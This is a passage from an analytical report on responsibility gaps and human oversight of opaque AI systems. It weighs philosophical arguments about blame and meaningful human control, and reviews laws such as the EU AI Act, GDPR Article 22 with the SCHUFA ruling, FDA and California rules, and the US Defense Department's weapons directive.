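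Sparrow thinks a human check on each attack would avoid the problem only until faster combat and vulnerable radio links pushed armies to remove the check. He also describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns sensor data into icons that mark aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision whether to fire, but relies on an icon that may be wrong. The radiologist is in much the same position unless she has time to study the scan.

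Sparrow's conclusion does not apply to medicine. Patients sometimes die even when everyone treated them properly, and few people think this makes medicine unjust. So there might be nothing wrong with using the network even if the patient has nobody to blame.

### Four gaps, and which of them need opacity

Blame is only one of the things that the patient may be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias dealt only with the gap in blame, which they call culpability, and they distinguish four gaps in all:

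| Gap | What is missing | The tumour case | Dependence on developer-level opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Developer, hospital and radiologist all have a fair excuse | Partial: opacity makes errors harder to foresee, but so does a long chain of contributors |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another | The radiologist cannot tell the patient why the network found nothing | Strongest here, though secrecy can have the same effect |
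| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its conduct to a forum | A public hospital cannot explain the result to an inquiry | Partial: outsourcing or secrecy can be enough |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and meet a duty to prevent harm | A manager assumes that safety is the developer's job | None: the manager could make this mistake with a points score |

The last column goes somewhat further than Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, but it follows from the causes they give. For public accountability, they mention private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems of some American states. A contractor who will not explain a failure may still understand it. For active responsibility, they describe a manager who sincerely believes that the comfort her products bring is a public benefit and that their harmful effects are not her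 concern. They also describe soldiers who know the law but lack the training, or the capacity to resist pressure from superiors, to use a new weapon lawfully.

A late explanation can close the gap in moral accountability but leave the gap in culpability open. Suppose researchers take several weeks to work out why the network missed the tumour. The hospital can then tell the patient what went wrong, which restores a good deal of moral accountability. But the radiologist is no more blameworthy than before, because nobody knew the explanation when she signed.

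### Is releasing the network already a fault?

Many critics reply that Matthias looks for fault at the wrong moment. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, compares two drivers who kill pedestrians. One has an excuse because he did not know that someone had drugged his drink. The other chose to drink before driving. He may have had no control over the car when it crashed, but he is to blame because he could foresee the danger when he started drinking. Khomkhunsorn concludes that responsibility requires only partial or indirect control. A developer who releases an unpredictable network, or a hospital that adopts one, has that much control and knows there will be errors.

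Matthias partly anticipates this. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without proper warnings, but calls that a different matter. He also rejects statistical knowledge as an answer, because knowing how well most elevators perform does not rule out an error. This is the weakest step in his argument. The drunk driver also has only statistical knowledge, since most drunk drives end without a death, and nobody excuses him on that ground.

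Still, the comparison with drunk driving does not settle the tumour case, because the hospital adopted the network to save lives. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 10 of every 100 tumours. With the network's help they find 8 of those 10, but they start to rely on it and miss 4 that they would have found by themselves, so the number missed falls from 10 to 6. If the hospital could not keep the benefit without the new errors, the lower total justifies its decision to adopt the network. But a patient whose tumour is one of those 4 is worse off because of the network, even though neither the hospital nor the developer acted wrongly towards her.

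Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, would say that there is no responsibility gap even here. In their view, either the harm is blameless, so there is no culprit to find, or some designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame. For them the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

The dispute then becomes about who decides what is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Society accepts that a bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers would set the acceptable level of risk and then judge themselves by it. They point out that courts in medical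 negligence cases have moved away from relying only on what the profession considers reasonable. They add that the users of an opaque system may not know whether it spreads the risk fairly. In the tumour case, the new errors might fall mostly on patients scanned on one type of machine, and the hospital would learn this only if it checked.

The objection therefore defeats Matthias's argument when someone released or adopted a system carelessly. When everyone took proper care, Matthias and his critics agree that nobody is to blame for the error, and disagree mainly about whether to call that a responsibility gap.

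### Institutions and many hands

A hospital may also be at fault when none of its staff is. Its technicians know the hospital replaced a scanner in March, its radiologists have noticed more missed shadows since the spring, and its complaints office has three similar letters, but nobody has seen all of this together. The hospital could have arranged for someone to do so. Bovens's definition allows an organisation to be the actor that answers to a forum.

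Sparrow excludes machines because they cannot suffer. A hospital cannot suffer either, but the people who own, run and work for it can feel the effects of a fine or a scandal, and can change how it works. A more serious objection to holding institutions responsible is that they often make blame harder to place. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, and that a rich company may simply pay the fine.

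The problem of many hands is an older difficulty, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. When many people contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to say whose contribution was the important one, or each contribution may be too small to deserve much blame. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example, a self-driving car involves a driver, a manufacturer, at least two software suppliers, other drivers whose journeys supply data, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry, also notes that responsibility for a failure becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex.

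When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to establish who is responsible, even if everyone could explain the software. If the hospital used a readable points score, a clerk might enter the wrong age, a supplier might send an old version, and a manager might cancel the second reading. Any expert could explain the result, but the patient might still spend years finding out whom to sue. The remedies are records of who did what and a named person who answers for the whole process. These would also help with an opaque network, but they would not explain why it missed the shadow.

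Veluwenkamp (*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, 2025) considers the usual concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". There is a good case for separating knowledge from control, because the two problems need different remedies. A patient who cannot find out which of twenty people was careless needs an investigation, but an investigation would not help a radiologist who must sign reports she cannot check, because her job itself has to change.

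### Denying the gap, living with it, or filling it

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, separates critics who doubt that such gaps exist from those who accept them but see little cause for concern. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap and regards moral responsibility as flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine. People do adapt their practices. A hospital, for instance, might apologise for its network's mistakes and stop trusting the network after a bad one. But flexibility alone does not answer Matthias's claim that nobody could *justly* take the blame, because extending responsibility to a radiologist who could not have seen the tumour would only make the practice less fair.

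Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain when they occur and why anyone should mind. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that the second question makes no sense. He thinks a responsibility gap that bothers nobody is as incoherent as a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is mostly about words, because Königs could replace "gap" with "harms for which nobody is to blame" and still ask what is bad about them.

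Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer a more substantial answer. They argue that people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, that victims are less likely to be compensated, and that people who have been wronged have no one to resent. Someone who shares Königs's optimism could reply that insurance can compensate victims and that regulators can punish carelessness before anyone dies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that legal rules are enough, because the state cannot check every professional decision and a liability claim requires provable harm. Who is right depends largely on how developers and hospitals behave under different rules, which philosophical argument cannot establish.

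Kiener (2025) thinks the problem is that many people are responsible for the same harm. In the tumour case, these could include the developer, the manager who bought the network and the radiologist who signed. In earlier work, he argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by declaring that they take responsibility, even if they were not at fault, and even after the harm has occurred. The hospital's medical director could do this. She would then owe the patient an honest account and perhaps an apology, but she would not have to feel the guilt of someone who had been careless.

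This would give the patient something that Matthias's argument seems to deny her, though not the reason for the miss, which the director does not know. Taking responsibility also works only if the director is free to refuse it. A radiologist whose contract makes her responsible for every report has not taken responsibility in the same sense, since she would lose her job if she declined.

### When blame lands on the wrong person

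Someone in the radiologist's position can become what Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to a failure absorbs the blame for it, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its owners. A person can be blamed in this way even when there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody deserves the blame.

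A final human check can make this worse. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply the title word to language that makes a system sound safe because it has a "human in the loop", when nobody has shown what that person achieves. They cite Ben Green's warning that rules requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. If the hospital gives the radiologist forty seconds for each scan, her signature does little to protect patients but lets the hospital blame her for mistakes.

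The two ideas lead to different predictions about what courts and inquiries will do after an opaque system causes harm:

- On the gap prediction, if the developer and deployer took reasonable care and the reviewer could not have known better, courts and inquiries will find nobody at fault. The victim will bear the loss unless insurance or a rule of liability without fault covers it.
- On the crumple-zone prediction, they will find against the driver, doctor or officer nearest to the harm, even though other people had more control.

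If they mostly find against the organisations that built or chose the system, both predictions are wrong.

Matthias's claim is about who can justly be held responsible, so a verdict alone cannot refute it. A court that convicts a blameless operator has not filled the gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following the philosopher John Danaher, note that having nobody to blame may strengthen people's desire for a scapegoat, so a gap in justified blame could itself produce crumple zones. A conviction is therefore evidence of a crumple zone only if the record shows that the convicted person had little control.

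Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian while in automated mode. Prosecutors charged the operator on board. She could have intervened, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But the company had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the authorities in Arizona had allowed this in order to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the company and the authorities fairly bear some of the blame, and that both owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

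### Control without access to the reasons

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Both apply to the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, not to the software alone.

Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the right people's reasons and to the relevant facts. In the tumour case, the reason is to find cancer and the fact is the shadow. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that the human part of the arrangement can do the responding. A radiologist who reads the scan herself, and whose opinion overrides the network's output, can therefore satisfy tracking without knowing why the network produced that output. If managers have cut her reading time to shorten the waiting list, the arrangement responds to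 their reasons instead.

Detecting tumours that no human reader can see depends entirely on the network. The hospital must then establish that the network responds to the tumour and not to something that accompanies it, like the word "portable" in Rudin's X-ray example. Because the network is opaque, this is hard to establish without extensive testing.

Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use

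- knows enough about what it can and cannot do, and
- understands that others may rightly hold her to account for it, and is able to live up to that role.

The person who satisfies the condition can be someone other than the reviewer. For example, the head of radiology, who has studied the error rates and can withdraw the network, may satisfy it when the radiologist on duty does not.

It is less clear whether the head of radiology also needs to know the reasons for particular outputs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that a commander who understands a weapon's limits, including its opacity, can deserve blame for deploying it. But they also write that to remain accountable to her patients, a doctor must be able to understand how her AI system works and explain her decision to them. When even the developers cannot fully explain the system, the head of radiology can meet the commander's standard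 but not the doctor's full standard. She can deserve blame for keeping a bad network in use and still be unable to tell a patient why it missed her tumour.

Khomkhunsorn denies that there is a culpability gap and considers accountability the more urgent problem, because people who rely on a machine may stop seeing its results as their own. This is called a "moral buffer", and it fits the drone experiment described earlier, in which overseers without a meaningful choice saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Khomkhunsorn's remedy is to use tracing to cultivate a sense of responsibility in the people involved. That seems right for a head of radiology with real authority, but it would mean training a radiologist who cannot check the result to feel responsible for something she does not control.

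Wood and Rebera agree that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee control. They would rely on practical judgment, a trained sense of what matters in a situation, which cannot be reduced to rules. For example, a targeting system may identify a person as a lawful target but miss the reasons to spare him. They also suggest treating judgment as a limited resource, so a hospital might reserve its radiologists' attention for the scans that need it most. Relying on judgment makes sense where the reviewer can see something that the machine does not take into account. It helps less when the radiologist cannot see the tumour, and a radiologist who learns of her missed tumours a year later, if at all, has little chance to develop a sense of when to distrust the network.

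### Do critics hold machines to a double standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) questioned whether it is fair to demand from machines explanations that people cannot supply either. A radiologist may call a shadow harmless because it "looks wrong for a tumour" and be unable to say more. Nobody can read the reason from her brain, and the account she gives afterwards may be inaccurate. Matthias had noted similarly in a footnote that because people cannot look into one another's heads, they have to rely on examinations, psychological tests and other observations of behaviour, much as engineers test a network. Patients also accept drugs such as lithium although nobody fully knows how they work.

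In some respects the network is easier to examine than the radiologist. Its developer can run a scan a thousand times, altering a shadow slightly each time, and record when the result changes. Nobody can test a person this way, because people remember the earlier scans and get tired. If the only question is how well outsiders can discover what produced a judgment, a blanket demand that machines be more transparent than people is hard to justify.

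But explanation is only part of accountability. A colleague can ask the radiologist whether she noticed the shadow and what she would do with the next one. Even if her answer is wrong about what happened in her head, it commits her to a standard, and the hospital can check whether she keeps to it. A regulator can suspend her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful. A language model can also answer such questions, but it has nothing comparable at stake if its answers are false.

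This difference justifies treating people and machines differently, but it does not show that hospitals should avoid opaque networks. The hospital can withdraw the network, and the patient can question and seek sanctions against the people who built it, bought it and signed the report. They may understand no better than she does why it missed her tumour, but they can tell her what they knew about its errors and why they thought it safe enough to use.

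## Laws that require a human reviewer

Governments that allow opaque systems in serious decisions usually require a person to take part. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input and suggest that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other evidence.

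These numbers do not show how common each approach is worldwide, because ten of the documents concern just two American uses: risk scores in the criminal courts and a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The approaches require very different things of a reviewer. A signature may be enough for the first, while the second requires that the reviewer have the power to refuse. Only the third requires the reviewer to understand the system, so it is the hardest to satisfy when the developers do not fully understand it either.

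### Article 14, item by item

The European Union's AI Act goes into the most detail. Its high-risk category includes systems that score people for credit and many that form part of medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers, which the Act calls "providers", must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must, "as appropriate and proportionate", enable the overseer to do five things.

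The loan officer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The lender could meet this requirement by testing its network. The officer could learn, for example, that the network is unreliable for applicants who recently moved from abroad. She would not need to know why it rated a particular applicant badly. But testing reveals only the limitations that someone thought to test for, and an opaque network may have others.

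Under Article 14, the reviewer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Training can make her aware of it, but the medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that their software was sometimes wrong, and many followed it anyway. The article does not require anyone to show that awareness reduces errors.

The loan officer must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods. This requirement matters most for opaque models, and it has at least two possible readings. On a narrow reading, the officer must know that a score of 0.2 means that about one in five similar borrowers defaulted. On a broad reading, she must know why this applicant scored 0.2. The broad reading would exclude many large networks from high-risk uses, and the verb "interpret" seems a thin basis for such a large restriction. The reference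 to available tools also suggests that legislators expected the tools to be imperfect. But the narrow reading gives the applicant little protection. The officer could read the Shapley values correctly and still not know that the applicant's recent credit applications mattered only in combination with her short credit history.

The reviewer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Opacity does not affect this power, since the lender only has to provide a button and a policy that lets her press it, but she may not have a reason to press it.

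Finally, the reviewer must be able to intervene in the system or bring it to a safe halt, through a stop button or something similar. This suits a machine that runs continuously, such as a surgical robot, but is less help to an applicant whose score has already reached the bank.

These items cover two of Sterz and colleagues' proposed conditions for effective oversight, causal power and epistemic access, and touch on a third, self-control. They do not mention the overseer's intentions or how much time she has for each case. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on the overseer's own responsibilities, and the final Article is still addressed mainly to the provider.

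Article 14 also does not generally require a final human check. A bank could comply by having a supervisor watch a sample of decisions and step in when something looks wrong. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This check makes sense because the reviewers can compare the two faces themselves. But EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that the two-person rule is disproportionate, and these are some of the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

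### The deployer's duties, and when they begin

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. Managers who forbid staff to override a program, as some did in Poland's job centres, would seem to deny them that authority. It is less clear that a hospital would break the rule by giving a radiologist forty seconds for each scan. "Support" could include time, but the Article sets no minimum time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

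Other duties in Article 26 are easier to meet with an opaque model. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital that sees its network missing more tumours can do this before anyone has found the cause. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and at least six months. Logs could help an inquiry establish what the network reported and when. Six months would have been too short for the patient whose tumour was found a year later, so a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period would be misapplying the rule.

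None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would enforce the rules. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, hiring and public benefits.
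- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.
- 2 August 2030 for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

Existing systems outside the public sector are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A bank that starts using a network in November 2027 and does not change its design may therefore never have to comply. It is uncertain whether retraining the network on newer loans would count as a change in design.

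The European Commission's guidance so far concerns which systems are high-risk. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) went out for consultation in May. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that a person at the end of the process does not change the system's purpose. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, human involvement can still help a provider claim an exemption, for example if the system only improves work that a person has already completed.

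A final human check does not take a system out of the high-risk category. If it did, a lender could avoid the duty to provide competent oversight by adding an incompetent overseer.

Bollard, King and colleagues noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that guidance on complying with the duties would come later. The Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but none appeared to have come out by early October 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced its own *Human oversight guideline*. Until the Commission or a court takes a position, providers will have to decide for themselves what it means to interpret an opaque output correctly.

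### When the score is already the decision

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on contract or consent must still at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

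Lenders could try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer approve each refusal, since the decision would then seem not to be "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22.

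A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms. It would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

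The court in Wiesbaden that heard her appeal saw that she might not be able to get the information the GDPR requires about automated decisions from either company. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide the information. The lender would have to, but could not, because SCHUFA had never shared it with the lender.

The National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring* reports that the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. A loan officer's signature therefore does not take the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR if she relies mainly on the score.

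The Court did not ban credit scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden, where judges were to decide whether an exemption in German law permits it.

SCHUFA knew the factors and weights behind its scores but kept them secret, and the division of work between two companies made the scoring even more opaque. If SCHUFA had used a neural network that its own developers could not explain, the ruling would still have made it responsible for the score, but it would have had less to disclose. What explanation the law could then require is a separate question for the rules on disclosure and liability.

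The Court's test depends on how people behave, which makes it hard to evade but also hard to apply. Suppose a bank's officers follow the score in 98 of every 100 files. They may be copying it, or they may be reading each file and reaching the same conclusion. To tell these apart, a regulator would need to know what else the officers saw, how long they spent on each file, and whether those who disagreed with the score faced consequences. A more accurate score is also, awkwardly, more likely to count as the decision, because officers have more reason to rely on it.

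### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office took a similar view before the SCHUFA case. In 2020 guidance quoted by Green, it warned that a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the idea into statute. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated in Britain if it is taken without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what kind of involvement counts.

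The same Act made it easier to automate decisions. An organisation may now make most significant decisions without a person if it informs those affected, lets them make representations, and allows them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore has less reason to present an automated decision as a human one, though it can still avoid the safeguards if its reviewer passes the test.

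A decision made with an opaque model can satisfy the British test, because the test concerns the person's part in the decision and does not require her to understand the model. An officer who reads the whole file and can refuse to follow the score probably passes, but one who sees only the score can hardly add anything meaningful, however senior she is. The SCHUFA ruling came after Britain left the EU, so it does not bind British courts. A credit agency there could still argue that only its client makes a decision.

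### Software that a doctor can check

American law on medical software addresses more directly whether the reviewer can check the advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many programs as medical devices, and their makers may have to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some programs that advise health professionals. One condition is that the program must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

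Another condition excludes programs that analyse medical images, so the network that missed the tumour could not qualify even if its developers could explain every result.

Some programs read a patient's record and recommend a drug. If the program applies a published guideline, the doctor can look it up and see whether it fits. If the program is a trained network, the developer can describe the training data, the general method and the test results, and the FDA's guidance on these programs recommends information of this kind. The doctor can use it to judge how much to trust the program on average, but not to learn why it recommended this drug for this patient. Since the statute refers to the basis for the *recommendations*, a network whose developers cannot supply those reasons seems unlikely to qualify for the exemption. A developer could reply that the doctor reviews the basis when she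 checks the same record against medical literature, but that argument works only for a choice between familiar drugs, not for a prediction that no doctor could make from the record.

In January 2026, the FDA made its guidance more lenient on a different point. In the 2022 version, it treated a program's giving a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a reason to regulate the program as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for that reason alone if only one option is clinically appropriate. A doctor given one suggestion may find it harder to think of alternatives, so the change makes her ability to review the basis for the recommendation more important.

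A program that fails the test is still legal, but it must go through the FDA's device rules unless another exemption applies. The regulator then examines evidence that the doctor cannot assess. This is a better way to handle opacity than asking her to understand what the developers do not, and it is similar to how regulators approve drugs whose mechanism is unknown. It depends on the FDA demanding good evidence.

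### Insurers' refusals in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

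The law does not require a person to confirm that care *is* necessary, so an insurer can automate its approvals and have its doctors review only cases where a mistake would leave someone untreated.

The law also bars the software from relying solely on data about groups, and requires that state regulators be able to inspect it. A network learns from groups of past patients, but it can take an individual patient's record as an input. An inspector could test whether the record affects the output by changing details in it and running the network again.

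An insurer can therefore use an opaque model under SB 1120 if a doctor has her own reasons for each refusal. The law's weakness is that this is hard to prove. It tells her what to consider but does not set a minimum review time or require her to form a view before she sees the software's recommendation. A doctor who refuses treatment after a glance at the recommendation breaks the law, but her refusal may look the same as a careful one unless the insurer records how she worked.

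### Judgment over the use of force

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how the department may develop and field such weapons. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing where, when and for how long to use one.

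The directive requires the department to test the weapon under realistic conditions and to give it controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

A weapon with an opaque targeting network could pass all of this if it performed well in the tests. The senior officials would then be in a similar position to the head of radiology. They could answer to Congress for judging the weapon reliable enough, but perhaps not explain why it attacked a particular truck. Test results are also weaker evidence in war than in a hospital, because an enemy has a strong incentive to create situations the tests did not include. The word "appropriate" leaves the department to decide how much human judgment is enough,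 and the department can change the directive because it is the department's own policy.

### Green's two objections

Green doubts that such requirements protect people. His first objection is that policymakers rarely cite evidence that reviewers can do what the rules require, and that most of the research suggests they cannot. Besides automation bias, he points to evidence that people who override algorithms often make the result worse. He applies this objection even to "meaningful" oversight, since most officials in high-stakes settings can already override the algorithm. He mentions one exception, an evaluation in Allegheny County in which child-welfare staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

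The second objection, which Wilson and colleagues cited as a warning, is that the requirement helps agencies and vendors defend flawed systems. The documents in Green's survey include examples. The developer of COMPAS acknowledged that its program could make mistakes and advised staff to use their judgment and override it as appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges had discretion over how much weight to give them. Neither argument shows that judges can tell which scores are wrong.

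This objection depends on the first. If reviewers in a particular office do catch most of the serious errors, the office is entitled to point to them. That is why Green proposes to make agencies prove it, in two stages:

1. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all. It must also present evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
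2. The agency must publish this justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

He calls this institutional oversight. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or cannot be trusted would fail at the first stage, even if a human reviewer were added.

The proposal suits opaque models because an agency can measure how often its staff catch a model's errors without knowing why the model makes them. It would also have made Robodebt harder to launch, because the agency would first have had to show that its staff could stop false debts.

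The difficulties are practical. A small council cannot run a large trial for every program it buys, and evidence from a neighbouring council may not apply to staff with heavier caseloads. When a program forecasts something, such as whether a child will come to harm, the agency may never learn which decisions were wrong, as with the lender. A strict standard of proof could also keep out a program that makes fewer mistakes than staff do alone. Green would presumably accept delay for the sake of caution, but delay also harms people if existing decisions are bad. The fairest comparison is between the program and what the agency does now, including its mistakes.

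### What the person is for

People disagree about oversight partly because they want different things from the human. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that a human in the loop might play. The three legal scholars disagree on how far to trust algorithms, and they take no side on whether a human or a machine should decide. They criticize lawmakers for adding a person without specifying what that person's job is.

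The right-hand column below applies their roles to an opaque network such as the lender's.

| Role | What the person contributes | How much opacity interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, bias, or advice that does not fit an unusual case | A great deal, unless she has separate evidence |
| Resilience | Takes over or shuts the system down when it fails | Little, if the failure is visible |
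| Justificatory | Gives reasons that make the decision legitimate | A great deal, unless she has reasons of her own |
| Dignitary | Treats the affected person with respect | Little, if she has time to listen |
| Accountability | Bears liability or censure | Does not prevent blame, but can make it unfair |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that someone has acted, or represents human values | Very little, which makes the role easy to abuse |
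| Friction | Slows the process down | Not at all |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human in the job | Not at all |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | Partly: she can explain the procedure but not the output |

The first and fifth roles, catching errors and answering for them, are the two jobs that this report separates. A law can easily make a reviewer answer for errors without making it possible to catch them, which turns the reviewer into a moral crumple zone. Roles can also conflict, since a reviewer whose purpose is friction should take her time, while one who must stop a failing machine has to be quick.

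Crootof and colleagues call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that an algorithm lacks a quality such as compassion or common sense, and add a human to supply it. They assume that the combination will have the strengths of both, but it may have the weaknesses of both, along with new ones such as automation bias. Crootof and colleagues cite the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to add a human to the process.

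They want lawmakers to state the person's role and then, drawing on lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, regulate the whole arrangement, including the design of the equipment, the people using it and the organisation they work in. For example, a hospital regulator could set a minimum reading time for the radiologist, or require her to record her own opinion before she sees the network's. Article 26 partly does this by requiring competence, authority and support, but without such specific rules, the hospital decides what is enough.

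### Someone to appeal to

The best reason to require a human reviewer, even one who catches few errors, is that officials apply general rules to people whose circumstances the rule-makers did not foresee. Green himself accepts that this is a good reason to give officials discretion. For example, a woman may have missed several loan payments because her husband emptied their joint account. Her credit record shows the missed payments but not the reason, so the network never received it. A person who hears her story can see why it matters.

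Dignity is part of the case for human review. The applicant may reasonably want someone to consider her as an individual before a bank or a state does something serious to her, even if the answer remains no. A sceptic can fairly object that a courteous official who can only follow the score merely appears respectful, but the objection is weaker when the official listens and has the authority to reach a different decision.

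The right to contest a decision also has a practical benefit, because an applicant who appeals brings evidence that neither the network nor the first reviewer had. The official hearing the appeal can check that evidence and find that the score rested on someone else's debt, without knowing how the network produced the score. The official can then give her own reasons for the decision. Because the network is opaque, the applicant may still not know which of her circumstances to dispute, so the official should go through the whole record with her and not only the parts she challenged.

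This suggests that a lender might get more from its staff by having them review appeals instead of approving every output. Suppose it refuses 10,000 applicants and an officer spends 40 seconds on each, about 111 hours in all. If 300 applicants appeal, the same hours would allow about 22 minutes per appeal, enough to read a file and make a telephone call.

But the other 9,700 would then have no human check, and some of their refusals would be wrong. Green points out that a right to human intervention, which twelve of the policies in his survey include, relies on people to ask for help after the harm has occurred, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Those who appeal may be better educated or more persistent than those who do not. The lender could reduce the problem by reviewing a random sample of the uncontested refusals. Where a wrong decision cannot be undone, as in an air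 strike, a check can protect the victim only if it happens before the decision is carried out.

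## Controlled experiments: do reviewers catch the errors?

Laws that require a reviewer are based on the assumption that she will correct more mistakes than she introduces. She can introduce mistakes by overturning right decisions, and if the system is accurate, she will see far more right decisions than wrong ones.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, which leaves 300, but she also overturns 4% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 380. Her review therefore raises the total number of errors from 500 to 680.

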